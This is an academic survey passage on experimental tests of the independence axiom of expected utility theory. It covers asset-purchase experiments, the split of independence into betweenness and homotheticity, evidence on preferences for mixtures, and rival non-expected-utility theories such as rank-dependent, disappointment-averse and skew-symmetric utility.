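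Calculating the expected-utility score is harder because each budget contains infinitely many combinations. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) considers only combinations made up of zero and the payoffs that appear in the participant's purchases. It proves that if an expected-utility function fits the purchases on this finite grid, then one fits them on the full budgets. The problem therefore reduces to a finite list of linear inequalities, without assuming that the participant is risk-averse.

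Only 27 participants (16.1%) satisfied the generalized axiom exactly, and nobody's purchases exactly fitted a utility function that respects dominance. With a pass mark of 0.95, 63.1% passed the test for some utility function, 28.0% passed for one that respects dominance, and 16.1% passed for expected utility. About six times as many people failed the dominance test or the one before it as passed both and then failed expected utility.

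The individual results show the same pattern. For 85.1% of participants, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected-utility score. The first gap averaged 0.125 and the second 0.023. For 65 people, requiring expected utility as well as dominance didn't lower the score.

The 85.1% figure is slightly uneven because it compares failures of ordering and dominance combined with failures of independence alone. When we separate the three at the 0.95 threshold, 36.9% of participants fail to fit any utility function, another 35.1% fail when we also require dominance, and the expected-utility form still adds the fewest failures, at 11.9%.

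Transitivity seems to have little to do with the failures. Every participant who broke the generalized axiom also broke the weak one. Twenty-three people had some longer cycles with no direct contradiction, but they had direct contradictions elsewhere. For all but four participants, the shrinkage that removed the direct contradictions also removed every other cycle. Theories that keep completeness but drop transitivity therefore don't explain these purchases.

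### Do the scores hide failures of independence?

Random error can hide a violation of independence, because it counts against ordering and dominance first and the drop to the third score includes only what is left. Suppose that a participant's slips alone would give a dominance score of 0.88, and that a genuine violation of independence alone would give an expected-utility score of 0.92. Shrinking the budgets to 88% accounts for the slips, but it can easily remove the evidence against independence too. Both scores would then be 0.88, and the violation would not show up. Similarly, a large direct contradiction can hide a smaller cycle in the result about transitivity.

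Dembo and colleagues have several replies. They drew 1,000 random halves of each participant's purchases and recalculated the scores. The shortfall up to dominance was significantly larger than the further drop for 84.5% of participants. The scores from the halves also closely matched the scores from all 50 purchases, which suggests that occasional lapses were not responsible. (Models of random error need a section of their own.)

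Their better reply uses simulated participants who choose at random but have the same dominance scores as real people. If people had arbitrary preferences that respect dominance, plus some error, their expected-utility scores should look like those of the simulated participants. The real participants' scores were higher. Among real participants with dominance scores above 0.95, the shortfall up to dominance was the larger of the two for 65.5%, compared with 4.2% of simulated participants. For dominance scores between 0.8 and 0.85, it was larger for all the real participants and nearly all the simulated ones, so we can learn nothing about independence from the comparison for people that inconsistent. Two thirds of the real participants scored above 0.9, where the comparison is much more informative.

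I think this reply succeeds against the idea that people were choosing arbitrarily within the limits of dominance.

It is less effective against the rival theories, since someone with Allais's preferences would also be much closer to expected utility than a random chooser. Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay later compared the theories on the same purchases, in work that Dembo and colleagues cite. On average, expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation, and its rivals captured 85.2%.

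The experiment also had to be able to detect violations of independence. Dembo and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants who chose at random but respected dominance perfectly. With three assets, just over 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility. With two assets, more than 80% did, so a high score in a two-asset experiment is weak evidence for independence.

Shrinking budgets may be the wrong way to measure departures from expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) point out in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* that shrinking a budget changes how much a buyer can spend but not the relative prices, while expected utility with risk aversion mainly restricts how people respond to relative prices. They instead calculate how far a buyer would have to misperceive relative prices for the purchases to fit expected utility. In three surveys with 3,724 participants,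 two equally likely states and 25 purchases each, the median participant in each survey would have had to misjudge a relative price by a factor of more than three. Even among the 795 people with perfect efficiency scores for general utility maximization, the size of the required misperception varied as widely as in the full sample.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same person. One participant bought almost equal amounts of the two assets every time and had an expected-utility efficiency score of 1. But this person often bought slightly more of whichever asset was more expensive, so the price measure put them very far from expected utility.

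On average, participants violated dominance in six to nine of their 25 purchases. The price measure counts those violations too, so these results don't show that independence fails more often than Dembo and colleagues found. Dembo and colleagues also tried a measure based on how far each purchase would have to move, using sets of ten purchases. For 73.8% of participants, the extra movement needed to satisfy expected utility was less than half the movement needed to satisfy dominance.

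### Could Allais's pattern appear at all?

Allais changed the probabilities of three fixed prizes. In the asset experiments, the probabilities are fixed and the payoffs change, so it isn't obvious that the participants had a chance to violate independence in the way he described.

They did have a chance to put too much weight on certainty, because buying equal amounts of every asset guarantees the payoff. An example that Polisson and colleagues give in general form works with these numbers, for a fair coin:

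| Price of heads asset | Price of tails asset | Units bought (heads, tails) | Also affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 10, 10 | 14, 8 |
| $1 | $0.50 | 14, 14 | 10, 22 |
| $1 | $0.40 | 8, 22 | 10, 14 |

Here u(10) means the utility of $10, and so on. Under expected utility, the first purchase implies 2u(10) ≥ u(14) + u(8), and the second implies 2u(14) ≥ u(10) + u(22). Adding these gives u(10) + u(14) ≥ u(8) + u(22). But in the third purchase the buyer chose 8 and 22 when 10 and 14 would have cost less, which implies the opposite. The purchases satisfy ordering and dominance and fit rank-dependent utility, a rival theory in which a payoff's weight depends on whether it is the better or worse of the two.

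Three equally likely states also allow a version of the common-consequence effect. If two combinations pay the same amount in the third state, that amount cancels under expected utility and shouldn't affect the choice between them. But the shared payoff has a probability of one third, compared with 89% in Allais's example, and no one faces a risk as small as his 1% chance of getting nothing. Dembo and colleagues note that Allais's pattern tends to appear when some probabilities are small, which they say partly explains why their results differ from those of older experiments. Their design leaves out those cases, and it also leaves out exact common-ratio pairs, since no two pairs of winning chances made from thirds have the same ratio.

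*What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2016) describes a more general limit. If the probabilities stay at one third each, someone whose utility function for money changes with the probabilities buys assets exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. The same person can violate independence when choosing between lotteries with different probabilities.

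### What happens when the states are not equally likely

Polisson and colleagues analysed an earlier two-asset experiment with 93 Berkeley undergraduates, who also made 50 purchases each. For 47 of them the two states were equally likely, and for the other 46 the chances were one third and two thirds. The percentages that passed at the 0.95 mark differ a good deal from one design to another:

| Experiment | Any utility function | Respecting dominance | Expected utility |
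|---|---|---|---|
| Dembo and colleagues: three equal states | 63.1% | 28.0% | 16.1% |
| Polisson and colleagues: two equal states | 68% | 49% | 38% |
| Polisson and colleagues: two unequal states | 63% | 57% | 26% |

With unequal states, 29 people made choices consistent with some utility function. Requiring dominance as well rules out only 3 of them, and requiring expected utility rules out another 14. Rank-dependent utility fits 24 of the 26 who satisfied dominance, so much of the behaviour that expected utility can't explain looks like the kind that theories without independence are meant to explain.

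The final step in the three-asset experiment is small partly because the states were equally likely. With equal probabilities, dominance implies that swapping payoffs between states makes no difference, which is also a large part of what expected utility requires. With unequal probabilities, dominance requires less, so independence adds more.

Dembo and colleagues consider the unequal case less suitable for their comparison, and add that even there the departures from ordering and dominance are as large as those from independence. This result is much weaker than the one for equal states. They also analysed 956 people in two-asset experiments with equal states and found that the shortfall up to dominance was the larger one for 88.9% of them, but their own simulations showed that these experiments have low power.

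Polisson and colleagues suggest having the same person buy assets under several sets of probabilities. Kubler and colleagues report that a 2016 experiment by Polisson and others did this and found evidence that people's utility functions change with the probabilities. Someone whose utility function changes this way could pass the expected-utility test at each fixed set of probabilities and still violate independence when choosing between lotteries.

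## Splitting independence into betweenness and homotheticity

If we vary the probabilities instead of the payoffs, we are back in the probability triangle, where independence makes an agent's indifference curves straight and parallel. These are separate requirements. Curves can be straight without being parallel, and Burghart and colleagues showed in 2014 that they can also keep a form of parallelism without being straight. Each requirement has its own axiom, so anyone who violates independence must violate at least one of the two. (Burghart published the final version of the work alone in 2020.)

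### The theorem

The two axioms are:

- Betweenness: a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. If A ≻ B, every mixture of them ranks strictly between them, and if the agent is indifferent between A and B, every mixture is equally good.
- Homotheticity: mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.

The word "homotheticity" comes from consumer theory, where a shopper with homothetic tastes who has twice as much money buys twice as much of everything. Here, the chance of getting something better than the worst outcome plays the role of money.

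The theorem is that if an agent satisfies ordering, continuity and dominance, then it satisfies independence if and only if it satisfies both betweenness and homotheticity.

Independence implies both homotheticity and betweenness. Homotheticity is the special case of independence where the third lottery is the worst outcome. To get betweenness, suppose that A ≻ B. Mixing both with A shows that A is better than the mixture of A and B, and mixing both with B shows that the mixture is better than B.

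The other direction has a geometric proof in three steps.

1. Betweenness makes indifference curves straight. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, every lottery on the line segment between them is equally good. The same goes for any lottery C further along the line, past B. In that case B is a mixture of A and C, so if the agent preferred either A or C to the other, B would rank strictly between them. But B ties with A, so C must tie with A too.
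2. Homotheticity makes indifference curves scaled copies of each other. Mixing a lottery with the worst outcome moves it in a straight line towards the bottom right corner of the triangle, where the worst outcome is certain. If we shrink an indifference curve towards that corner, we therefore get part of another indifference curve.
3. Straight scaled copies are parallel. Shrinking a line towards a point doesn't change its slope. Start with the indifference line through the middle outcome for certain. Its shrunken copies pass through every worse lottery. For a better lottery D, shrink D's own indifference line until D lands on the starting line. The two lines now share a lottery, so they must coincide, which means that D's line was parallel to the starting line all along.

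Straight, parallel indifference curves are what the expected-utility formula produces, so the agent satisfies independence.

Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, proves a version for any finite number of outcomes with a much weaker continuity axiom, but shows that betweenness and homotheticity don't imply independence by themselves. An agent that ranks lotteries by the best prize's share of the total chance of winning, and breaks ties by the total chance, satisfies both conditions. It prefers a lottery with a 20% chance of each prize to one with a 10% chance of each, but its preference reverses when both lotteries are mixed half-and-half with the best prize, which violates independence. This agent is strange, because it violates dominance as well as continuity. It would take a 1% chance of the best prize over a coin flip between the best prize and the middle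 one, which violates dominance.

### What common-ratio questions miss

Common-ratio questions mix both lotteries with the worst outcome, so they test homotheticity but not betweenness. An agent that violates only betweenness will never show the common-ratio effect.

In an invented example, the prizes are $0, $10 and $30, and an agent scores each lottery as a + b + √(ab), where a is the chance of winning at least $10 and b is the chance of winning $30.

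| Lottery | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for sure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-third chance of $30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Half-and-half mixture of the two | 2/3 | 1/6 | 7/6 |

The agent is indifferent between the sure $10 and the gamble but prefers a mixture to either, so it violates betweenness. Dividing every chance of winning by four divides every score by four, so the ranking stays the same and there is no common-ratio effect.

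However, the agent shows a common-consequence effect. It prefers a 17% chance of $30, which scores 0.51, to a 50% chance of $10, which scores 0.50. If a 50% chance of nothing in each lottery is replaced with a 50% chance of $30, the choice is between a 67% chance of $30, which scores 2.01, and a coin flip between $30 and $10, which scores 2.21. The agent switches to the safer option, much as Allais's respondents did when the shared part of the lotteries improved.

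Ozbek defines a third condition, translation independence, which says that replacing the lottery that two mixtures share with another of the same weight never changes which mixture is preferred. The common-consequence effect violates this condition. Given a strong form of continuity, translation independence is equivalent to betweenness and homotheticity together, so an agent who violates either must show a common-consequence effect somewhere. Common-consequence questions can therefore detect both kinds of failure but can't distinguish them. The many common-ratio experiments that found no effect are evidence for homotheticity, but not for or against betweenness.

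### Choices that separate the two

To separate the two axioms, Burghart and colleagues let people choose from a whole segment of the triangle, made up of two lotteries and mixtures of them. Suppose the prizes are 0, 20 and 40 francs, and an agent picks the midpoint of each of these segments:

| Segment | One end | Other end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 20 francs for sure | 50% chance of 40 | 25% chance of 40, 50% chance of 20 |
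| Steeper | 90% chance of 20 | 60% chance of 40 | 30% chance of 40, 45% chance of 20 |

Under betweenness, an agent who prefers one end of a segment should pick the available lottery closest to that end, so an agent who picks the midpoint must be indifferent along the whole segment. But these segments cross at the lottery with a 20% chance of 40 francs and a 60% chance of 20. The agent would therefore have to be indifferent among all the lotteries on both segments, which would make a 60% chance of 40 francs no better than a 50% chance and violate dominance. An agent who satisfies ordering and dominance and picks both midpoints therefore violates betweenness. Curved indifference curves that satisfy homotheticity fit both choices.

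Segments that don't cross can't rule out betweenness in this way, since both could be indifference curves, but they can rule out homotheticity. Suppose the agent makes these choices:

| Segment | One end | Other end | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 90% chance of 20 | 70% chance of 40 | S: 7% chance of 40, 81% chance of 20 |
| Flat | 80% chance of 20 | 40% chance of 40 | R: 36% chance of 40, 8% chance of 20 |

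Multiplying both of R's winning chances by about 1.66 gives a lottery on the steep segment. The agent picked S instead, so S is at least as good. By homotheticity, a 60% chance of S (and otherwise nothing) is then at least as good as R. An 84% chance of S is on the flat segment, where the agent picked R, so R is at least as good as an 84% chance of S. Together, these imply that a 60% chance of S is at least as good as an 84% chance of S, which contradicts dominance.

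Betweenness allows these choices as long as the indifference curves are steeper near S than near R, which is also the usual way to explain the Allais and common-ratio effects with straight curves.

The economist Hal Varian devised the general test in 1983. It multiplies scaling factors like these around every possible cycle of choices and looks for a contradiction. With three prizes, the test requires only that the best prize's share of the total chance of beating the worst prize never fall as segments get steeper. A segment is steeper if each extra percentage point of risk of getting the worst prize adds more to the chance of getting the best one. In the crossing example, the share rises from a third to 40%, which is consistent with homotheticity. In the second example, it falls from 82% on the flat segment to 8% on the steep one, which violates homotheticity.

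### The Zurich experiment

Burghart and colleagues ran their experiment in Zurich in 2013. Participants chose from 14 segments with prizes of 0, 20 and 40 Swiss francs, and from 14 more with prizes of 20, 40 and 60. Each segment offered nine evenly spaced lotteries, and the computer picked one choice at random to pay out. Every lottery gave each of its three prizes a positive probability, so nobody could choose a certain payoff. The screen showed the final probabilities, so participants didn't have to calculate them from a two-stage mixture.

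The independence test relies on an expected-utility maximizer having a single critical slope. On steeper segments, the agent should pick the lottery nearest the risky end, and on flatter segments, the lottery nearest the safe end. The agent can pick a lottery in between only on a segment with exactly the critical slope.

Few people passed either test exactly, so the researchers looked for each participant's largest consistent subset of choices (the Houtman–Maks index). Someone whose 14 choices satisfy homotheticity only after two are removed scores 12. To set cut-offs for a good score, the researchers simulated 15,000 people who chose at random. Participants needed at least 10 consistent choices in each prize range for homotheticity and at least 11 in each for independence.

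| Result | Participants |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 37 |
| Passed homotheticity but failed independence | 37 |
| Failed both | 36 |

By the theorem, the 37 people in the middle row must violate betweenness. The usual versions of prospect theory imply violations of both axioms, and most competing theories keep betweenness and drop homotheticity. These people would therefore belong to a class that theorists have largely neglected.

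The working paper's table shows that 74 people passed the homotheticity test, but its summary diagram shows 76. The groups in the diagram can add up to 112, two more than the sample of 110, so 74 is almost certainly correct.

The researchers recruited 162 people but analysed only 110. They excluded 15 for choosing dominated lotteries and 19 whose choices were too inconsistent to fit a utility function. They excluded another 18 who picked the same end of every segment in at least one prize range, because the tests couldn't detect a violation in such choices. Some of these 18 may have been rushing, but an expected-utility maximiser who strongly dislikes or likes risk would make the same choices. Counting all 18 as satisfying independence would raise the share who do from 34% to 43%.

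The worst outcome is also different in the two prize ranges, 0 francs in one and 20 in the other. An agent could satisfy homotheticity when lotteries are mixed with 0 francs and violate it when they are mixed with 20. Passing in both ranges is therefore a stronger requirement than the axiom applied to all the prizes together.

### Could the middle group be expected-utility maximizers who make mistakes?

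The experiment infers violations of betweenness from its tests of independence and homotheticity, so an error in either could put people in the wrong group. The results without any allowance for error give some reason to worry. Nine participants satisfied homotheticity perfectly in both prize ranges, and nine satisfied independence perfectly. Independence implies homotheticity, so these must be the same nine people, and nobody satisfied homotheticity perfectly in both ranges while violating independence. Within each range, only one person did. The middle group of people who violate only betweenness exists only because the cut-offs allow for some inconsistent choices.

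People with homothetic tastes can make mistakes too, so we shouldn't expect perfect scores, but small mistakes affect the two tests very differently. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer always chooses the lottery next to the correct end of the segment. On the segment from a sure 20 francs to a 60% chance of 40, this mistake changes the average payoff by only 0.40 francs. Under independence, each of these choices implies indifference along the whole segment, which can't be true of two segments with different slopes. At most two of the 14 segments have the same slope, so this person scores 2 out of 14 for independence. The same choices score 14 out of 14 for homotheticity, because the best prize's share still rises with the slope.

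Real mistakes would be less regular, but if people are more likely to land near the middle of a segment when its ends are almost equally attractive, their choices will tend to move gradually from the safe end to the risky end as segments get steeper. This pattern worsens the independence score but does little damage to the homotheticity score, so an expected-utility maximizer who makes such mistakes could easily end up in the middle group.

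The cut-offs don't address this problem because they compare participants with simulated random choosers, not with expected-utility maximizers who make mistakes. The random choosers also differ between the two tests. For homotheticity, they picked from all nine lotteries. For independence, they picked only between the two lotteries at the ends of each segment, where an expected-utility maximizer would nearly always choose.

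This makes the independence test much harder to pass. Someone picking at random from all nine lotteries would choose one of the two end lotteries only two times in nine, and would very rarely make even 7 consistent choices in both prize ranges. Of the 110 participants, 37 passed the independence test, and 79 would have passed if the cut-off had been 7.

The homotheticity cut-off was also stricter than the independence cut-off, which works in the opposite direction. Simulated choosers reached the independence cut-off about 7% of the time and the homotheticity cut-off only about 0.03% of the time. A homotheticity cut-off of 8 would have been about as lenient as the one for independence, and 96 participants would have passed it. Reasonable changes to the method can therefore make the middle group much larger or smaller, so I wouldn't put much weight on the figure of one third.

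The group that passed both tests may also contain people who violate betweenness. Someone who dislikes mixtures will always pick an end of the segment, just as an expected-utility maximizer does. If this person's preferences are homothetic, the choice of end depends only on the slope, so the experiment can't distinguish this person from an expected-utility maximizer. To detect a dislike of mixtures, we have to ask people to compare a mixture with each of its parts.

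### Testing betweenness directly

Prelec (1990), in *A “Pseudo-endowment” Effect, and its Implications for Some Recent Nonexpected Utility Models*, gave Harvard undergraduates a booklet of choices that included these three lotteries:

- C: a 34% chance of $20,000
- D: a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000
- E: a 17% chance of $30,000.

Lottery D is a mixture of C and E, with one seventeenth of the weight on E. Betweenness therefore requires D to rank between them. But 76% of the students preferred both D to C and C to E, so they ranked the mixture above both of its parts.

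Prelec explains the result with lottery tickets. Someone with 34 tickets for the $20,000 prize will happily swap two of them for one ticket to win $30,000, since a 33% chance of winning something feels much like a 34% chance. Swapping all 34 tickets at the same rate would halve the chance of winning, which almost nobody wanted to do.

The students also chose between a 2% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000, which are C and E with the winning chances divided by 17. Here 73% chose the $20,000 option. At least 49% of the students must therefore have violated betweenness while choosing consistently between C and E and their scaled-down versions. The same combination was inferred for the middle group in the Zurich experiment, but in this case the evidence for the betweenness violation is direct. One pair of questions isn't enough to show that these students satisfied homotheticity in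 general, and Prelec chose the lotteries because prospect theory predicts the effect.

Other experiments found violations in both directions. Prelec reports that in a 1984 study by Chew and Waller, 27% of responses violated betweenness, with a slight tendency to favour mixtures when the prizes were gains. Colin Camerer ran 24 tests in the late 1980s and mostly found that people disliked mixtures when the prizes were gains. The main exception resembled Prelec's questions. Starting with a 60% chance of $10,000, 72% of people would give up 20 percentage points for a 10% chance of $25,000, but 78% refused to give up 40 points for a 20% chance of $25,000.

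Burghart and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho asked people to compare pairs of lotteries on the same segment. Violations of betweenness were widespread, and cyclic preferences didn't explain them. The violations were less systematic when people were shown the mixtures as two-stage lotteries, which suggests that people don't always obey reduction. An experimenter who presents mixtures in two stages is therefore testing reduction along with betweenness.

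*Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* shows that, for lotteries with two outcomes, we can rewrite prospect theory in a form that satisfies betweenness and makes almost the same numerical predictions. Two-outcome lotteries lie on the edges of the probability triangle, so choices between them reveal little about whether the indifference curves bend in the interior.

### Letting people choose their own mixture

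Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) ran the largest of these tests in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, giving 144 undergraduates in San Diego 79 segments each, with prizes of $2, $10 and $30. Participants moved a slider between two lotteries. Moving the slider revealed a pie chart of the mixture's final probabilities, and participants had to type in their choice to confirm it. No lottery on a segment dominated any other, so choosing a mixture did not in itself violate dominance.

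Of the 144 participants, 136 picked a mixture at least once, and mixtures made up 44.6% of all choices. An expected-utility maximizer can pick mixtures only on segments that share a single slope, but 131 participants picked them on segments with different slopes, and only one participant's choices fitted expected utility exactly.

Mixing on two slopes violates independence but not necessarily betweenness, since the segments might not meet. But Feldman and Rehbeck built all 79 segments from eight starting lotteries, so anyone who mixed on more than eight segments must have mixed on two that share a starting lottery. Those two segments have different slopes, and under betweenness both would be indifference curves through the shared lottery, which is impossible if the person also satisfies ordering and dominance. At least 56 people mixed on more than half of the segments, so at least 39% of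 the sample made choices incompatible with betweenness.

These results are less vulnerable to near misses than the Zurich results. Feldman and Rehbeck's findings were similar when they ignored mixtures within five percentage points of either end of the slider. To check whether participants were moving the slider aimlessly or leaving it near the middle, where it started, they also simulated 5,000 people of each kind and measured how many of each person's choices could fit a preference that respects dominance. All 144 participants were more consistent than 95% of the simulated people who stayed near the middle, and 141 were more consistent than 95% of those who stopped at random.

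As in Zurich, though, neither comparison is with an expected-utility maximizer who makes mistakes. Such a person would probably mix most often when the two ends of the segment offered roughly balanced trade-offs, as participants did. But participants also mixed when one end was a much better deal, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

Feldman and Rehbeck then looked for signs that people mixed on purpose. After the slider questions, participants chose between the two ends of a segment three times in a row, knowing in advance that the question would repeat. Someone who wants a mixture can approximate it by picking one end twice and the other once. The proportions in these repeated choices correlated with the same person's slider choices, at 0.42 for one pair of lotteries and 0.33 for the other.

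I think this supports a real taste for mixtures, but not decisively. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two lotteries might stop the slider somewhere in the middle, and answer differently when the question repeats, without wanting to mix. Feldman and Rehbeck acknowledge that expected utility with a common kind of random error can produce the same observable choices as a model in which people prefer to spread their choices.

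## What rival theories of risky choice keep and give up

A taste for mixtures is one way to violate independence, and economists have built formal theories of many others. They usually keep most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, replace independence with something weaker, and prove a new representation theorem. The resulting formula includes expected utility as a special case but has extra adjustable parts. Once economists have set those parts using an agent's answers to a few questions, they can use the formula to predict the agent's other choices.

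If a formula that comes from giving up one axiom fits an agent's choices, that is a reason to suspect the agent violates that axiom. The strength of that reason depends on the evidence against formulas that give up a different axiom.

### Theories with straight indifference curves

The broadest of these theories replaces independence with betweenness. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, proved that an agent who satisfies ordering, betweenness, and mild forms of continuity and dominance gives each lottery the score v that solves

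Σ u(z, v) · p(z) = v,

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. This is expected utility, except that an outcome's utility depends on how good the whole lottery is. The best outcome always has utility 1 and the worst 0. To find the other utilities, Dekel takes one indifference line and imagines an expected-utility maximizer whose lines are all parallel to it. That imaginary agent's utilities are the right ones for lotteries on the line. Another line may have a different slope, and so different utilities.

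Weighted utility is a narrower theory with a simpler formula:

V = Σ w(z)u(z)p(z) / Σ w(z)p(z).

The weight w(z) makes some outcomes count for more than their probability. If we extend the indifference lines beyond the triangle, they all meet at one point, or are parallel if the agent maximizes expected utility.

Its key axiom relaxes the requirement to mix in equal proportions. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B. Under independence, half A and half C is as good as half B and half C. Under weighted utility, the agent might need only four ninths of B to match half of A, but the proportion must be the same whatever C is. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes someone who breaks this rule without seeming unreasonable:

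- Keeping the status quo is as good as a coin flip between winning $2,000 and losing $1,000.
- A coin flip between the status quo and winning $2,000 is as good as an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000.
- A coin flip between the status quo and losing $1,000 is as good as a 30% chance of winning $2,000 and a 70% chance of losing $1,000.

A 50% chance of the status quo matches a 40% chance of the original coin flip in the second case and a 60% chance in the third. No weighted-utility formula fits this pattern, but a general betweenness formula can.

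Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds just one number, β, to expected utility. An outcome is disappointing if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery itself, and disappointing outcomes get 1 + β times their usual weight. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, write the value as the v that solves

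v = [Σ u(z)p(z) over the other outcomes + (1 + β) Σ u(z)p(z) over disappointing outcomes] / [1 + β × chance of disappointment].

Take Allais's prizes, with utility 0 for nothing, 0.87 for a million and 1 for 5 million. An expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would choose L2 and L4. If β is 1, the values are

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.87 | 0.870 |
| L2 | (0.89 × 0.87 + 0.10) / 1.01 | 0.866 |
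| L3 | (0.11 × 0.87) / 1.89 | 0.0506 |
| L4 | 0.10 / 1.90 | 0.0526 |

The agent makes Allais's choices, L1 and L4. Doubling the weight on L2's 1% chance of nothing is enough to make L1, the sure million, better than L2. In the second pair, both lotteries will probably pay nothing, so the extra weight lowers both values by nearly the same proportion and L4 stays better.

### Theories with curved indifference curves

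Some early rivals to expected utility replaced each probability p with a weight π(p). This weighting can violate dominance. Suppose a 10% chance has weight 0.15 and a 20% chance has weight 0.25. A lottery with a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99 then has a total weight of 0.30, so the theory values it above a 20% chance of $100, which dominates it. Fishburn notes that Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory had this problem, and that they assumed people discard dominated options before evaluating the rest.

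Rank-dependent utility avoids the problem by applying the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Let x be the chance of getting at least the middle prize and y the chance of getting the best. If the three utilities are 0, u₂ and 1, the formula is

V = u₂ · g(x) + (1 − u₂) · g(y),

where g increases from 0 to 1. Moving probability to a better outcome raises x or y or both, so it always raises V.

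The key axiom, which Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Non-Linear Utility Theory*, call ordinal independence, concerns lotteries that share a "tail", meaning that their chances are the same above some point or below it. Changing the shared tail doesn't affect the preference, as long as it remains a tail. Compare these two lotteries:

- an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $30
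- a 40% chance of nothing, a 40% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $30.

If we replace $30 with $20 in both gambles, the agent must keep its preference. If we replace $30 with $0, its preference may change, because the shared outcome moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Similarly, Allais's questions replace an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing.

Quadratic utility multiplies probabilities together:

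V = Σ Σ φ(z, z′) · p(z) · p(z′).

Quadratic utility values a lottery as if the agent drew from it twice, gave each pair of results a score, φ, and took the average score. *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) bases the theory on an axiom called mixture symmetry. If A and B are equally good, then, for example, a mixture with 30% of A and 70% of B is as good as one with 70% of A and 30% of B. The axiom also allows betweenness preferences, and agents who switch between the two kinds as lotteries improve.

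Quadratic utility allows a risk-averse agent to either like or dislike mixtures of two equally good lotteries. Chew and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over rank-dependent utility, in which an agent is risk-averse exactly when it never prefers such a mixture to the lotteries themselves. Rank-dependent utility therefore can't describe a risk-averse person who likes mixtures, as many of Feldman and Rehbeck's participants seemed to.

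In cautious expected utility, an agent has several utility functions. For each function, it finds the sure sum that is as good as the lottery, and it values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, give an agent two utility functions for money, −exp(−0.0002m) and m^0.8. The first function gives the lower value for an 80% chance of $4,000, about $2,904, so the agent prefers $3,000 for sure. When both chances are divided by four, m^0.8 gives the lower values, $535 for a 20% chance of $4,000 and $530 for a 25% chance of $3,000. The agent now prefers the chance of $4,000, and this reversal is the common-ratio effect.

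The axiom behind this formula is negative certainty independence. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure outcome, and we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions, the mixture containing the first lottery must be at least as good as the one containing the sure outcome. An agent may therefore switch away from the safe option when it stops being certain, as in the common-ratio effect, but may not switch towards it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020) prove that Gul's agents obey this axiom when β is positive, and that the cautious formula reproduces their preferences exactly. We therefore cannot tell from choices between lotteries whether such an agent dislikes disappointment or is unsure of its own utilities.

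### Giving up transitivity

All these theories give each lottery a score, so preferences can't form a cycle. Skew-symmetric utility scores pairs of lotteries instead. The agent prefers A to B when

Σ Σ φ(z, z′) · A(z) · B(z′) > 0,

where φ(z, z′) measures how much the agent would rather have z than z′, and φ(z′, z) = −φ(z, z′). If φ(z, z′) is always u(z) − u(z′), this is expected utility. David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed similar theories in 1982, in which people anticipate regretting the result they could have had.

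Fishburn gives an example with pay raises. An advantage of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 percentage points is worth 1.2, 3, 6, 8 or 9.8 respectively. The agent compares three gambles, each of which gives no raise if it fails:

- a 90% chance of a 6% raise
- a 72% chance of an 8% raise
- a 61% chance of a 10% raise.

To compare the first two gambles, suppose their results are independent. Only the first succeeds with probability 0.252, only the second with probability 0.072, and both with probability 0.648. The first gamble's net advantage is 0.252 × 6 − 0.072 × 8 − 0.648 × 1.2, or about 0.16, so the agent prefers it. By the same calculation, the agent prefers the second gamble to the third, and the third to the first.

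Skew-symmetric utility can also explain preference reversals, in which people choose a likely modest prize over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. If the prices show what the gambles are worth to them, these people violate transitivity. Fishburn mentions that Edi Karni and Zvi Safra instead explain reversals with rank-dependent utility, which keeps transitivity. Experimenters often elicit prices through a random procedure, so naming a price becomes a choice between lotteries. Someone who violates independence may then name a price that differs from the gamble's value to them.

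The table shows which conditions each family of theories keeps when the agent is not an expected-utility maximizer. Where the theory allows it, the entries apply to utilities and weights for which better outcomes always improve the score.

| Theory | Transitivity | Dominance | Betweenness | Homotheticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness theories, including weighted utility and disappointment aversion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
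| Direct weighting of probabilities | Yes | No | Not in general | Not in general |
| Rank-dependent utility | Yes | Yes | No | In special cases |
| Quadratic utility | Yes | Yes | No | In special cases |
| Cautious expected utility | Yes | Yes | In special cases | Not in general |
| Skew-symmetric utility | In special cases | Yes | Yes | No |

Chew and Epstein (1989) note in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories* that the betweenness and rank-dependent families overlap only in expected utility. An agent's choices across all lotteries can therefore fit both families only if it maximizes expected utility, but a finite list of its choices may well fit both.

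### Three example agents

Three invented agents show how an agent can violate one half of independence but satisfy the other. As before, x is the chance of winning at least the middle prize and y is the chance of winning the best.

- The mixing-averse agent has V = ½x² + ½y².
- The mixing-seeking agent has V = ½√x + ½√y.
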